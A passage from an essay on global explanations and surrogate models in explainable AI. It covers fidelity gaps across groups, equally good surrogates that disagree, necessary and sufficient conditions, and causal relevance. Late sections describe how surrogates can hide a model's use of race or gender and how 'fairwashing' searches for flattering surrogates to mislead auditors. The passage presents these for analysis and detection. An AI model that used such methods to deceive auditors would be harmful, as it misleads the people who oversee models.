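| Patient dies in intensive care | 21,139 | 2 (sex) | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Defendant reoffends | 6,150 | 2 (race) | 0.9 points | 2.3 points |

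Across all the combinations, the group with the lowest fidelity was between 0 and 13.5 percentage points below the average. The two largest shortfalls, 13.5 and 11.5 points, both came from surrogates of the neural network for law students. On the other three datasets, the shortfall never exceeded 1.5 points. A surrogate with good average fidelity can therefore have a serious gap for one group, but for groups defined by sex and race it often doesn't. The law school figures need some caution because the test set had only about 2,000 people in five groups of unequal size. Fitting the tree to equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps.

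Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result about judging a model's fairness from its surrogate. The surrogate's figure for the difference between two groups' refusal rates is off by exactly the difference between its average errors in the two groups, where errors in opposite directions within a group cancel. The lender's model refuses 100% of applicants from listed postcodes and 0% of the others, a difference of 100 points. The surrogate refuses 95% and 5%, a difference of 90. Its average error is −5 points in the first group and +5 in the second, which accounts for the missing 10.

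Later studies extend these findings, but mostly to local explanations. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to study LIME. The gaps grew when the training data covered only part of the disadvantaged group's range, and when the black box lacked a variable that affected the outcome. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six local methods on five language models and found significant differences between sentences about men and about women, even in models trained only on unbiased data. Neither study tested global surrogates, so they neither confirm nor revise the 2022 figures. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveyed more than 300 publications and still treats unequal explanation quality as an open problem. It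 cites evidence that quality is systematically lower for minorities, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority.

A natural repair is to require a minimum fidelity in every group, but the groups are hard to choose. The lender's surrogate has 95% fidelity for listed postcodes, for other postcodes, for people with an earlier default and for people without one. An auditor who checked each feature separately would find no problem, because the failure appears only when the two features are combined. Balagopalan and colleagues left out combined groups because the samples would have been too small. Requiring high fidelity in every combination of features would eventually reduce each group to a single input, which again amounts to requiring exact equality.

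### Equally good surrogates that disagree

There is often more than one surrogate with the best fidelity, or nearly the best. Statisticians call a similar situation among predictive models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the ε-Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the best observed loss. The definition carries over to surrogates if the loss is disagreement with the black box:

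R<sub>ε</sub> = { g ∈ G : L(g) ≤ (1 + ε) L(g*) }

Here g* is the best surrogate found in the class G, and L(g) is the share of inputs on which g differs from the black box. If g* differs from the black box on 5% of inputs and ε is 0.1, the set contains every surrogate that differs on at most 5.5%.

Suppose another lender's model refuses applicants who have at least two of three warning signs: late payments, high debt and a short time in their job. In 85% of files, the applicant has all three signs or none. In the other 15%, one sign differs from the other two, and each sign is the odd one out in 5% of all files. The rule "refuse if there were late payments" is wrong only when late payments are the odd one out, so its fidelity is 95%. The same is true of "refuse if debt is high" and "refuse if the job is recent". All three rules are equally short, and each mentions a feature that the model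 uses. (Surrogates can also rely on features that the model ignores, as the default rule does, which is worse.) A program that fits a one-question tree would choose among the three rules based on chance variation in the sample.

The three rules contradict one another. Any two of them give different outputs for 10% of applicants, and someone who asks what the model bases its decisions on will hear "late payments" from one analyst and "debt" from another. All three can count as explanations if an explanation only has to help people predict outputs, and a defender of that view may see nothing wrong with having several. Each rule is still better understood as a fragment of a fuller account. Together they suggest that all three signs matter, but none of them shows that the model needs two.

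Some disagreement between surrogates is harmless. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* that several different decision trees can exist for one problem. If two trees apply the same tests in a different order and always give the same outputs, they describe one function in two ways. Disagreement becomes a problem when equally good surrogates support different conclusions about the model. Researchers face a similar problem when several internal mechanisms fit one network.

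In engineering, the evidence is more encouraging. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that surrogates with similar prediction errors also had highly correlated SHAP attributions. It uses agreement between attributions to choose among surrogates that predict equally well, on the reasoning that very different models are unlikely to share the same accidental flaw. This check is reasonable, but it works only if the surrogates don't all have the same gap in their data. For example, ten analysts who all left postcodes out of the first lender's data could independently arrive at the default rule and agree perfectly.

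A surrogate can also closely match the original model's outputs while a feature has a different effect in each model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that the gap between explanations of the original and of its surrogate can be arbitrarily large. As an artificial example, suppose the original is f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) and the surrogate is g(x) = x. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01. The slope of g is always 1, but the slope of f varies between −9 and 11, so at many points a tiny increase in x lowers f and raises g. Replacing 1000 with a larger number would make the slopes differ even more, and the outputs would stay just as close.

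### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

In most of these cases, the defender responded by requiring the surrogate either to be simpler or to be accurate over more inputs. Meeting one of these conditions makes the other harder to meet. According to *Understanding surrogate explanations*, a developer has to balance the surrogate's complexity, its fidelity, and its coverage, which is the region of inputs it is meant to model. For a given coverage, the best available compromises between complexity and fidelity form a Pareto frontier, where a developer can improve one only by worsening the other.

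Reducing how much of the input space a surrogate covers improves the tradeoff between its simplicity and its agreement with the model. In one illustration, a tree with seven leaves agrees with a black box on 92% of the whole input space. On a small part of that space, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could match the 92%. But a surrogate that covers only a very small region is nearly useless for understanding the model as a whole.

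Changing coverage can also reverse the direction of a feature's apparent effect in a surrogate. The same paper fits logistic regressions to a neural network on two-dimensional toy data, using circles of different sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for smaller ones. The same reversal happens with f(x) = x². The best linear surrogate for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3 has a slope of 2, but for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0.5 the slope is −0.5. If a global explanation has to cover all the inputs, the developer has to report the first slope, even to a reader who will only encounter inputs from the second region.

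Combining several local models avoids some of this loss. *ExplainReduce* (2025) builds a global explanation by selecting a small set of local models, for example five, from a much larger number. Each can be simple because it covers only part of the space. Some complexity remains, though, because a reader has to learn all five models and know which one applies.

The trade-off does not hold for every model. The first lender's true rule, for example, is as short as the default rule and has perfect fidelity. For complicated models, however, the surrogate with the highest fidelity may not be the best one even for prediction, the defender's own purpose. The two trees from the previous section, with 15 and 60 nodes, disagree with the model on 6% and 4% of inputs. If readers misapply the small tree 5% of the time and the large one 12% of the time, they are sure to predict the model correctly at least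 89% of the time with the small tree, but only 84% with the large one.

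## Whether every global explanation must be a surrogate

The surrogate definition also requires every global explanation to be a surrogate. A counterexample would be an account of a whole model that explains something about it but cannot replace it, because the account doesn't give an output for every input.

Researchers disagree about whether such an account could qualify. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018), which is mainly about local explanations, treats explanations "as models themselves" that approximate the original. According to *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), an explanation "need not capture the full behavior" of a model as long as it communicates important insights. Because both are definitions, choosing between them requires examples.

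### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Let φ be a condition on a model's inputs, such as "the postcode is on the list", and let c be one of the outputs. φ is a global sufficient condition for c if the model returns c whenever φ holds:

for every x in X: φ(x) ⇒ f(x) = c

φ is a global necessary condition for c if the model returns c only when φ holds:

for every x in X: f(x) = c ⇒ φ(x)

In other words, if a necessary condition for c fails, the output is something other than c.

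*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) defines a global explanation problem as a model and one of its outputs, without any particular input. Both conditions are global in this sense.

Suppose a new lender's model uses three yes/no features and follows this rule:

refuse ⇔ (low income and earlier default) or listed postcode

An analyst gives the loan officers two statements about it:

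1. A listed postcode is sufficient for refusal.
2. "Low income or listed postcode" is necessary for refusal.

| Postcode | Low income | Earlier default | Combinations | Model's output | Officers can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Yes or no | Yes or no | 4 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Other | No | Yes or no | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| Other | Yes | Yes | 1 | Refuse | Nothing |
| Other | Yes | No | 1 | Accept | Nothing |

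Both statements are exactly true, but they determine the output for only six of the eight combinations. The officers know that they can't predict the output for applicants with a low income and an unlisted postcode. A surrogate with 95% fidelity gives an output for every applicant, but its readers usually can't tell which outputs are wrong.

One can also measure how much the statements rule out. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible functions from three yes/no features to two outputs. Statement 1 alone is compatible with 16 of them, statement 2 alone with 64, and the two together with only four.

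Further conditions can settle the remaining combinations. "Earlier default or listed postcode" is also necessary for refusal, so the officers can infer that the model accepts someone with a low income, no earlier default and an unlisted postcode. "Low income and earlier default" is sufficient, which settles the last combination. Logicians call the shortest sufficient conditions of this kind prime implicants and the shortest necessary ones prime implicates. Marques-Silva notes that one can derive either group from the other. Here the necessary conditions are "low income or listed postcode" and "earlier default or listed postcode". The only ways to meet both without a superfluous item are to have a listed postcode, or to have both a low income and an earlier default, and these are the two sufficient conditions.

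Sufficient conditions can be informative even when people already have a readable model with perfect fidelity. Marques-Silva examines a 15-node decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. One path through the tree tests five squares before it reaches its output, but an x in each of the two right-hand corners is sufficient for that output, whatever the other three squares contain. Someone who read the path as the explanation would include three unnecessary conditions.

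### The strongest necessary condition

A necessary condition can be true but useless. For example, having a postcode is necessary for refusal if every applicant has one. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, therefore look for minimal necessary conditions, which hold for every input in the class and for as few other inputs as possible. They suggest using such conditions to detect bias, for example if being male is necessary for getting a loan.

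Their conditions are lists of items joined by "and", each comparing a yes/no feature with a fixed value or another feature. They leave out "or" because unlimited use of it would let an analyst describe every refused applicant in full and join the descriptions. The result would match the classifier exactly but could be exponentially long, like the table of every output in the previous section.

This restriction rules out Statement 2, which contains an "or", and the restricted language has no replacement for it. The five refused combinations have no feature value in common, and no two features are always equal or always different among them. The only necessary condition for refusal in this language is therefore the empty one, which everybody satisfies. Acceptance has a more informative necessary condition, "the postcode is not listed". Four combinations satisfy it, and the model accepts three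 of them.

An analyst can find the strongest condition by testing the items one at a time and keeping every item that all accepted applicants satisfy. This works because if they all satisfy item A and all satisfy item B, they all satisfy "A and B". With 20 features there are only 420 different nontrivial items to test, although there are more than a million possible inputs. For the same reason, any two minimal conditions pick out exactly the same inputs, even if their wording differs.

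How hard it is to test an item depends on the model:

- A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. To test whether an unlisted postcode is necessary for acceptance, a program fixes the postcode as listed and gives every other feature the value most favourable to acceptance. If the model still refuses this applicant, it refuses everyone with a listed postcode. This is very fast.
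- A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions whose branches can rejoin. A program can look for a path that leads to acceptance without guaranteeing the item. This is also efficient.
- For neural networks with hidden layers, the problem is co-NP-complete. One accepted applicant who lacks the item is enough to disprove the claim, and a program can confirm such a case by running the network once. But there may be exponentially many applicants to rule out before anyone can call the claim true, and no known method is fast in every case.

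For perceptrons and decision diagrams, checking that a condition is also minimal belongs to the same complexity class. For neural networks it is harder, because a program must still rule out exceptions to the proposed condition and must also find an exception to every item that would strengthen it. Problems that combine these two tasks belong to a class called D<sup>P</sup>. Calautti and colleagues point out that solvers for logical formulas often work well on such problems in practice, but they leave building and testing a program to future work.

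### Global reasons in counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations answer "why not?" questions by identifying what would have led to a different output. Most methods produce them for one person at a time. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, start from nine properties a method might have and prove which of them are compatible. They derive five types of counterfactual explanation. Three are local, and the two global types are necessary reasons and sufficient reasons.

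In an example from Amgoud and Cooper, a classifier recommends an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It returns "beach" on hot days, "mountain" on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if the friend likes skiing, and "cinema" otherwise. A hot day is a global necessary reason for "beach". There is none for "mountain", because the two combinations that produce it share no value. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can return a non-empty reason for every query while using only feature values that every input in the class shares.

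Amgoud and Cooper's global sufficient reasons are combinations of feature values that rule out a class. Hot weather and a friend who likes reading are each a sufficient reason against "mountain". In the lender's model, a good income together with an unlisted postcode is a sufficient reason against refusal, which is statement 2 in reverse. Sufficient reasons always exist, but this guarantee is weak because the complete description of any input with a different output counts as one. Six of the eight sufficient reasons against "beach" are complete descriptions. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better. They base this on earlier research showing that people prefer short explanations, not on an experiment with their own five types.

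For models written as logical formulas over yes/no features, checking a proposed global reason of either type is co-NP-complete. Finding one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. A program can find one by calling a logic solver at most once per feature. The most common type of local reason is much faster to check, because a program only has to change the stated values in one person's file and rerun the model.

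### When the global question is easier

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that for one kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, global explanations do not always take more computation than local ones. The paper defines a sufficient reason as a set of features, without values or a class. A set is locally sufficient if fixing those features at one applicant's values fixes the output, whatever happens to the other features. It is globally sufficient if it is locally sufficient for every applicant.

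An applicant with a low income, an earlier default and a listed postcode has two minimal local sets, one containing only postcode and the other containing income and default. The only global set contains all three features, because changing any one of them changes the output for some applicant.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal global set, whereas the number of minimal local sets for a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features. They then compare how hard it is to determine whether a sufficient set of a given size exists:

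| Model | For one input | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Fast | Hard (co-NP-complete) |
| Decision tree or diagram | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast |
| Neural network | Harder still (Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete) | Hard (co-NP-complete) |

For a perceptron, the local question is fast to answer because a program can calculate exactly how much each of one applicant's values adds to the total. The global question covers every possible applicant, so that shortcut isn't available. For a decision tree, the local question is hard because a program may have to search a huge number of candidate sets of features to find the smallest. For the global question, it can try removing features one at a time and will reach the same set in any order. For a neural network, checking each candidate is also hard. The local question involves many candidates, but for the global question the number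 of checks grows only in proportion to the number of features.

All these results concern the worst case, and the programs need access to the model's internals. Surrogates have a practical advantage because an analyst can estimate their fidelity just by running the model on a sample, whereas a sample cannot prove that a condition has no exceptions. If 1,000 random applicants include no exceptions, the analyst can be about 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.3% of applicants, but some may still exist. This is a good reason to use surrogates for large networks, but it doesn't show that a proven exact condition fails to explain the model.

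### The reply that every explanation contains a surrogate

A defender of the surrogate definition can argue that these conditions are surrogates after all. Anyone who understands the analyst's two statements can predict some of the lender's decisions. The statements therefore define a partial function, which gives outputs for some inputs and is undefined for the rest:

g(x) = refuse, if the postcode is listed  
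g(x) = accept, if the postcode is not listed and income is not low  
g(x) is undefined otherwise

Where g is defined, on six of the eight combinations, it has perfect fidelity to the model. Researchers who build surrogates already accept that coverage can vary. The argument seems to apply to any explanation that supports predictions. Even an account of a network's internal steps would contain a surrogate, since someone could follow the steps to get the outputs.

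This reply is correct for the lender's two statements, but it fails for some other global conditions. One example, from the outing case, is the single statement "a hot day is necessary for 'beach'". On a mild or freezing day, a reader can rule out "beach" but cannot choose between "mountain" and "cinema". On a hot day, all three outputs remain possible. The partial function that the statement defines is therefore undefined for all nine inputs, although the statement is true and excludes an output for six of them.

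Other statements relate inputs to each other. Marques-Silva describes a model that computes a student's grade from marks for quizzes, an exam, homework and a project. Higher marks never lead to a lower grade. Nobody can work out a single student's grade from this fact, but if one student got a B, anyone with at least the same mark in every component got a B or better. Similarly, a globally sufficient set of features, in the sense of Bassan and colleagues, guarantees that two applicants who match on those features will get the same output, but doesn't determine what that output is. The list of features supports predictions, although it isn't even a partial function from inputs to outputs. One may doubt that a bare list of features explains very much, and summaries of feature importance raise the same doubt.

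The defender could widen the notion again and associate each explanation E with the set of functions that are compatible with it:

F<sub>E</sub> = { h : E is true of h }

For the lender's two statements, this set has four members. The definition would then require only that f belongs to F<sub>E</sub> and that F<sub>E</sub> excludes some functions. The statements about the beach and the students' marks meet this requirement, but so does "the model refuses some applicants and accepts others", which excludes only two of the 256 possible functions. Under this definition, "every global explanation contains a surrogate" means only that every global explanation has some consequence for the model's outputs. That is plausible, but people who reject the surrogate view can accept it too, because it no longer implies that an explanation is a simpler model to use in place of the original.

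### Truth without average fidelity

Average fidelity is the wrong standard even for the lender's statements, where the partial function exists. Suppose 10% of applicants live in listed postcodes, and another 50% live elsewhere but have both a low income and an earlier default. An analyst could turn statement 1 into a complete surrogate, "refuse if the postcode is listed, otherwise accept". This surrogate is wrong about the second group, so its fidelity is 50%. Statement 1 itself has no exceptions, so it stays true however the mix of applicants changes, although the mix can affect how often it is useful.

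Conversely, if the model accepted one in a million applicants from the listed postcodes, statement 1 would be false, but a surrogate that refused all such applicants would lose almost no fidelity. This difference is unimportant for many purposes, but it matters to an auditor who must establish that a model never refuses anyone for a certain reason.

Researchers sometimes merge the two standards. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024), which deals with local explanations, uses "precision" and "fidelity" for the same criterion. Precision is the percentage of inputs that get the stated output, among those that satisfy a condition. If an analyst accepts a condition with 99% precision, the condition resembles a surrogate for part of the input space, and the defender's reply is much stronger. But an exact condition needs 100% precision, and the search for a minimal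 necessary condition also allows no exceptions. The surrogate formula, by contrast, lets a model's simplicity compensate for its errors.

The word "contains" causes a further difficulty, because people may be able to derive predictions from an explanation without those predictions being what makes it an explanation. Similarly, a recipe contains enough information to write a shopping list, but it is not a shopping list, and the quality of the list is a poor measure of the quality of the recipe.

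The defender's remaining option is to deny that partial conditions are global explanations. Guidotti and colleagues' definition would exclude them, but it would also exclude nearly every surrogate in use. A more moderate definition would require a global explanation to determine the model's output for most inputs. The lender's two statements might meet that standard, but a sufficient condition that applied to three applicants in a million would not. This standard reasonably treats coverage as a matter of degree, but it doesn't require an explanation to give an output for every input.

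## The requirement of causal relevance

The rule "refuse if there was an earlier default" matches 95% of the lender's decisions, but it still looks like a mistake, mainly because the lender's model does not use earlier defaults. Loan officers would learn more from a rough rule about postcodes, even if it made more errors. Philosophers of science encountered similar cases long ago, when they tried to define explanation in terms of prediction.

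### The flagpole and the birth control pills

On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, people explain a fact by deriving it from a general law and the particular circumstances. Suppose a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s while the sun stands at an angle α above the horizon. Then

s = h / tan α

With the sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. We can calculate the pole's height h just as reliably from the shadow's length s and the sun's angle α, using h = s × tan α. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high, because shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip would not change the pole, whereas a taller pole would cast a longer shadow.

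The philosopher Wesley Salmon described a man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes these pills becomes pregnant, so the man's case follows from a general truth. But the pills don't explain why he didn't become pregnant, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

Both derivations predict correctly every time, but changing the factor they predict from would not change the outcome. The default rule would therefore have the same defect even if its fidelity were 100%.

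Dependence inside a model can run in the opposite direction from dependence in the world. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow explains the program's output, even though it doesn't explain the flagpole's height. To find out whether a feature matters to a model, one therefore has to change that feature in the input and see whether the output changes.

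### Woodward's definition

The philosopher James Woodward made such changes part of the definition of explanation in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. He starts with an explanandum M, which states that some variable Y has the value y. An explanation E of M has two parts:

- (a) a generalization G that relates changes in a variable X to changes in Y, and
- (b) a statement that X has the value x.

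E explains M, at least minimally, if and only if three conditions hold:

- (i) E and M are true, or approximately true.
- (ii) According to G, Y has the value y under an intervention that sets X to x.
- (iii) Some intervention would change X from x to a different value x′, and G correctly describes the value y′ that Y would then have, where y′ is different from y.

Woodward defines an intervention so that it isolates the effect of X on Y. It has to override whatever normally determines X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of anything else that influences Y. Editing one entry in a loan applicant's file meets these conditions, but events in the applicant's life often don't. For example, someone who defaults on a loan may have to move to a cheaper area, which also changes her postcode.

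Condition (iii) excludes both the shadow and the pills, because no intervention on either would change the outcome. The definition is otherwise lenient, since it allows G to contain errors and requires only one correctly described change for a minimal explanation.

Woodward's explanandum is a single fact, such as the refusal of one applicant. But G covers a range of values, so it is the part of his definition that could serve as a global explanation.

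### A version for black boxes

Stefan Buijsman, also a philosopher, adapted Woodward's definition to black boxes in 2022. Suppose a model f returns f(x₁) for an input x₁. In Buijsman's version, an explanation of this output is a generalization G that meets two conditions:

G(x₁) = f(x₁) ± δ

G(x₂) = f(x₂) ± δ for at least one input x₂ with f(x₂) ≠ f(x₁)

Here δ is the largest acceptable error. G has to match the model on the actual input and on at least one input with a different output.

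The second condition matters because the statement "a listed postcode is sufficient for refusal" would be true of a model that refused everybody, even though postcodes would make no difference to that model. Because this statement covers only refusals, Buijsman's version excludes it. To qualify, an explanation must also describe a case in which the model accepts someone.

But the default rule meets both conditions. It gives the right output for a refused applicant with an earlier default and a listed postcode, and for an accepted applicant with neither, and the two outputs differ. The robin rule meets the conditions in the same way, with one picture of a robin and one of something else. As stated, the conditions guarantee agreement on a pair of inputs with different outputs, but not causal relevance.

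The gap arises because x₁ and x₂ may differ in any number of features. These two applicants differ in both postcode and default record, and the rule is based on the wrong one. Buijsman presents his version as an application of Woodward's account, so he presumably had interventions in mind, but the formula does not include them. Requiring x₁ and x₂ to differ only in the feature that makes the difference according to G would repair it. The default rule then fails, because the lender's model gives the same output for any two applicants who differ only in their default records.

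The same idea gives a definition of causal relevance for a whole model:

feature j is causally relevant to f ⇔ there are inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature j, with f(x) ≠ f(x′)

A global explanation may present a feature as making a difference only if the feature is causally relevant to the model.

The minimal sufficient conditions from the previous section meet this requirement if the features can take their values in any combination. Suppose "low income and earlier default" is sufficient for refusal and neither half is sufficient alone. Then the model must accept somebody with a low income, and that person can't have an earlier default. If we add a default to her file and change nothing else, the model refuses her. The same argument works for every item in a minimal condition. The condition in Salmon's example isn't minimal, because "is a man" is sufficient without "takes the pills".

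### Changing the lender's files

An analyst can test the default rule directly by reversing the default record in each of the 1,000 applicants' files, so that people who had defaulted appear with clean records and the others appear with defaults. The analyst then runs both the model and the surrogate again.

After the edit, the model's decisions stay the same, while all 1,000 of the surrogate's change. The two used to agree on 950 applicants and now agree only on the 50 where they used to disagree, so their agreement falls from 95% to 5%.

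| Edit to every file | Decisions the model changes | Decisions the surrogate changes | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Default record reversed | 0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Postcode moved on or off the list | 1,000 | 0 | 5% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

The last row shows why ordinary test data did not reveal the problem. The surrogate follows the model closely when postcode and default record change together, as they usually do among real applicants. Its fidelity comes from the correlation between these two features. A stronger correlation would have made the result worse, since a surrogate of the same kind with 99% fidelity would fall to 1%.

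The error also has practical consequences. A refused applicant who believed the default rule might spend months getting a mistaken default removed from her record, and the model would still refuse her.

Agreement can also fall sharply when a feature is causally relevant. The second lender's model refuses applicants with at least two of three warning signs, and the surrogate "refuse if there were late payments" also has 95% fidelity. If an analyst reverses the entry for late payments in every file, the surrogate changes all its decisions, but the model changes only the 10% where the other two signs disagree. Agreement drops to 15%. Late payments are causally relevant to this model, but the surrogate exaggerates how often they matter. In the first lender's case, the evidence of irrelevance is that the model changed no decisions, and the fall in agreement shows only how much the surrogate overstated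 the feature's effect.

A defender of surrogates could accept all this and recommend measuring fidelity on edited files too. If the analyst pools the four sets of files in the table, each combination of postcode and default record occurs equally often, and the default rule's fidelity is 50%, no better than chance. This is good practice, but the defender who recommends it concedes an important point, because the reason for adding those files is to find out which feature makes the difference.

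Causal relevance, as defined here, is a fact about the model's function, as the defender says, so a surrogate that matched the model on every possible input would depend on exactly the same features. But average fidelity below 100% never guarantees this. Suppose the files also contain dates of birth, and a surrogate refuses people if their postcode is listed or they were born on 29 February. Its fidelity would be above 99.9%, but it would depend on date of birth, which the model does not use.

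### High fidelity with different features

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate can give almost the same outputs as a black box while using completely different features. Her main example is COMPAS, a secret score for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may use age and criminal history without using race. Race is correlated with both, so a surrogate could rely on race and still predict the scores fairly well.

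Rudin argues that ProPublica's model could not settle how COMPAS works, and she does not claim to know this herself. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That would be a better name, and the summaries can still be useful. If black defendants receive higher scores on average, that is a fact about the effects of COMPAS whether or not race is one of its inputs, and a court may want to know it. "The score is higher because the defendant is black" is a different claim, and it would be false if COMPAS did not use race.

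Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity on the data and still use none of the black box's features. In their proof, two features x₁ and x₂ always have the same value. The black box returns 1 if x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate returns 1 if x₁ is at least 0, so they agree on every input that occurs. If people would object to the use of x₂ but approve of x₁, the surrogate completely hides the black box's use of x₂.

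They also tested whether such a surrogate would mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model ought to use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often chose previous jail time and previous failure to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two most popular features. They treated this model as a black box, but it was a readable set of rules, so they could also show it to people directly.

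They fitted three surrogates to this model and showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, chosen at random. The students had to say whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | Yes | No | 9.1% |
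| First surrogate | 97.3% | No | No | 70% |
| Second surrogate | 98.9% | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third surrogate | 98.2% | No | Yes | 88% |

The second and third surrogates differ by less than one percentage point in fidelity, but trust in the same model was 10% with one and 88% with the other. The students' written reasons confirmed that they had mostly looked for race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

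Lakkaraju and Bastani had told everyone beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The warning evidently did not stop the students from treating the features in a surrogate as the features in the model. This is a reason to put causal relevance in the definition instead of in a disclaimer, though not a decisive one, because a clearer warning might have worked better. In a follow-up, six other participants could query the model's behaviour for particular groups, including by race and gender, and only one trusted the model.

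### Surrogates that make an unfair model look fair

A company could exploit this freedom on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, coined that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagined a company that expects an audit and looks for a surrogate that is fairer than its real model. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the positive output:

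unfairness = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) |

where ŷ is the output and s marks membership of a group defined by, for example, sex or race.

Their algorithm, LaundryML, adds this quantity to the usual surrogate formula. It searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × K

where K is the number of rules and β sets how much weight fairness receives. Suppose one rule list disagrees with the model on 4% of people and has an unfairness of 0.20, while another of the same length disagrees on 8% and has an unfairness of 0.05. With β = 0 the first list wins, as it would in an ordinary search for a surrogate. Once β exceeds about 0.21, the second one wins. LaundryML produces many such lists, so the company can choose the most convenient.

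Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two datasets known for their biases. One had census data on 32,561 people and was used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other had data on 6,167 criminal offenders in Florida and was used to predict who would reoffend within two years. They report finding high-fidelity rule lists that were considerably less unfair than the model.

Such a surrogate can hide a large disparity between groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a model refuses 60 of these 100 and 90 of the other 900. The refusal rates are then 60% and 10%. A surrogate that accepts 50 of the 60 refused minority applicants, and otherwise copies the model, refuses 10% of both groups. This removes the 50-point gap, but fidelity is still 95% because the surrogate differs from the model on only 50 applicants.

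In a second paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such surrogates also worked for people outside the group whose decisions the company had set out to explain. A surrogate made for one black box could also work for others. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice, and proposed measuring the risk by computing the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If that range is wide, the company can easily choose a flattering one.

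The two kinds of deception call for different checks. An auditor who can run the model on edited files can discover that it uses race or gender, as in the bail experiment. If the fairwashed surrogate in the arithmetic example uses only features that the model also uses, a test of causal relevance would not detect the deception. But an auditor who has the model's decisions can compute the refusal rates from them and doesn't need the surrogate. Fairwashing is most dangerous when an auditor can see only the company's surrogate.

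### Whether a mathematical object has causes

Buijsman himself later objected to causal language in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, which argues that a trained model is an abstract mathematical object and that, strictly speaking, nothing in it causes anything. People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand the function, not the electrical processes in one computer. Software is also a specification that many machines can execute, so it is not identical with any one of them.

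Other philosophers point out that feeding a mammogram into a neural network sets off a physical process that ends in a diagnosis. Buijsman accepts that this happens in each computer. But a faulty chip could also cause an output, and the fault would reveal nothing about the model.

If he is right, "causal relevance" is not quite the correct name, but the requirement still holds because the definition above mentions only inputs and outputs of f. Buijsman reaches a similar position and replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that the output would have been different if the input had been. He checks Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that changes to a model's input satisfy all of them, apart from their use of the word "cause".

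Counterfactual dependence is enough to show causal relevance only if the other features stay fixed. Someone could defend the claim "if this applicant had never defaulted, the model would probably have accepted her" by reasoning that people without defaults mostly live in unlisted postcodes, so she probably would have too. The claim is plausible on that reading, and it would make the default rule look like a good explanation, but it is false if her postcode is held fixed.

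The flagpole example also raises a problem about the direction of dependence. Counterfactual explanations that identify the smallest change needed for a different output support statements such as "if the output had been 'accept', the postcode would have been an unlisted one." Dependence then seems to run from output to input as well, so the output could seem to explain the postcode. Buijsman replies that a program executes its steps in a fixed order. Changing the input alters what the program computes later, but overwriting the output at the end does not change the input. This reply is convincing for accounts of how outputs depend on features, which most global explanations provide.

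Causal relevance is a requirement on explanations that say what a model's outputs depend on, but not on every explanation of a fact about a model. For example, a known theorem shows that no model can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases such as groups with equal base rates. The three definitions are equal shares of positive outputs, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. If more women than men carry a disease, the theorem explains why a test for carriers treats men and women unequally by at least one of these definitions. It explains this property of the model's function without naming any feature that an analyst could change, and the same explanation applies to every other model for that task.

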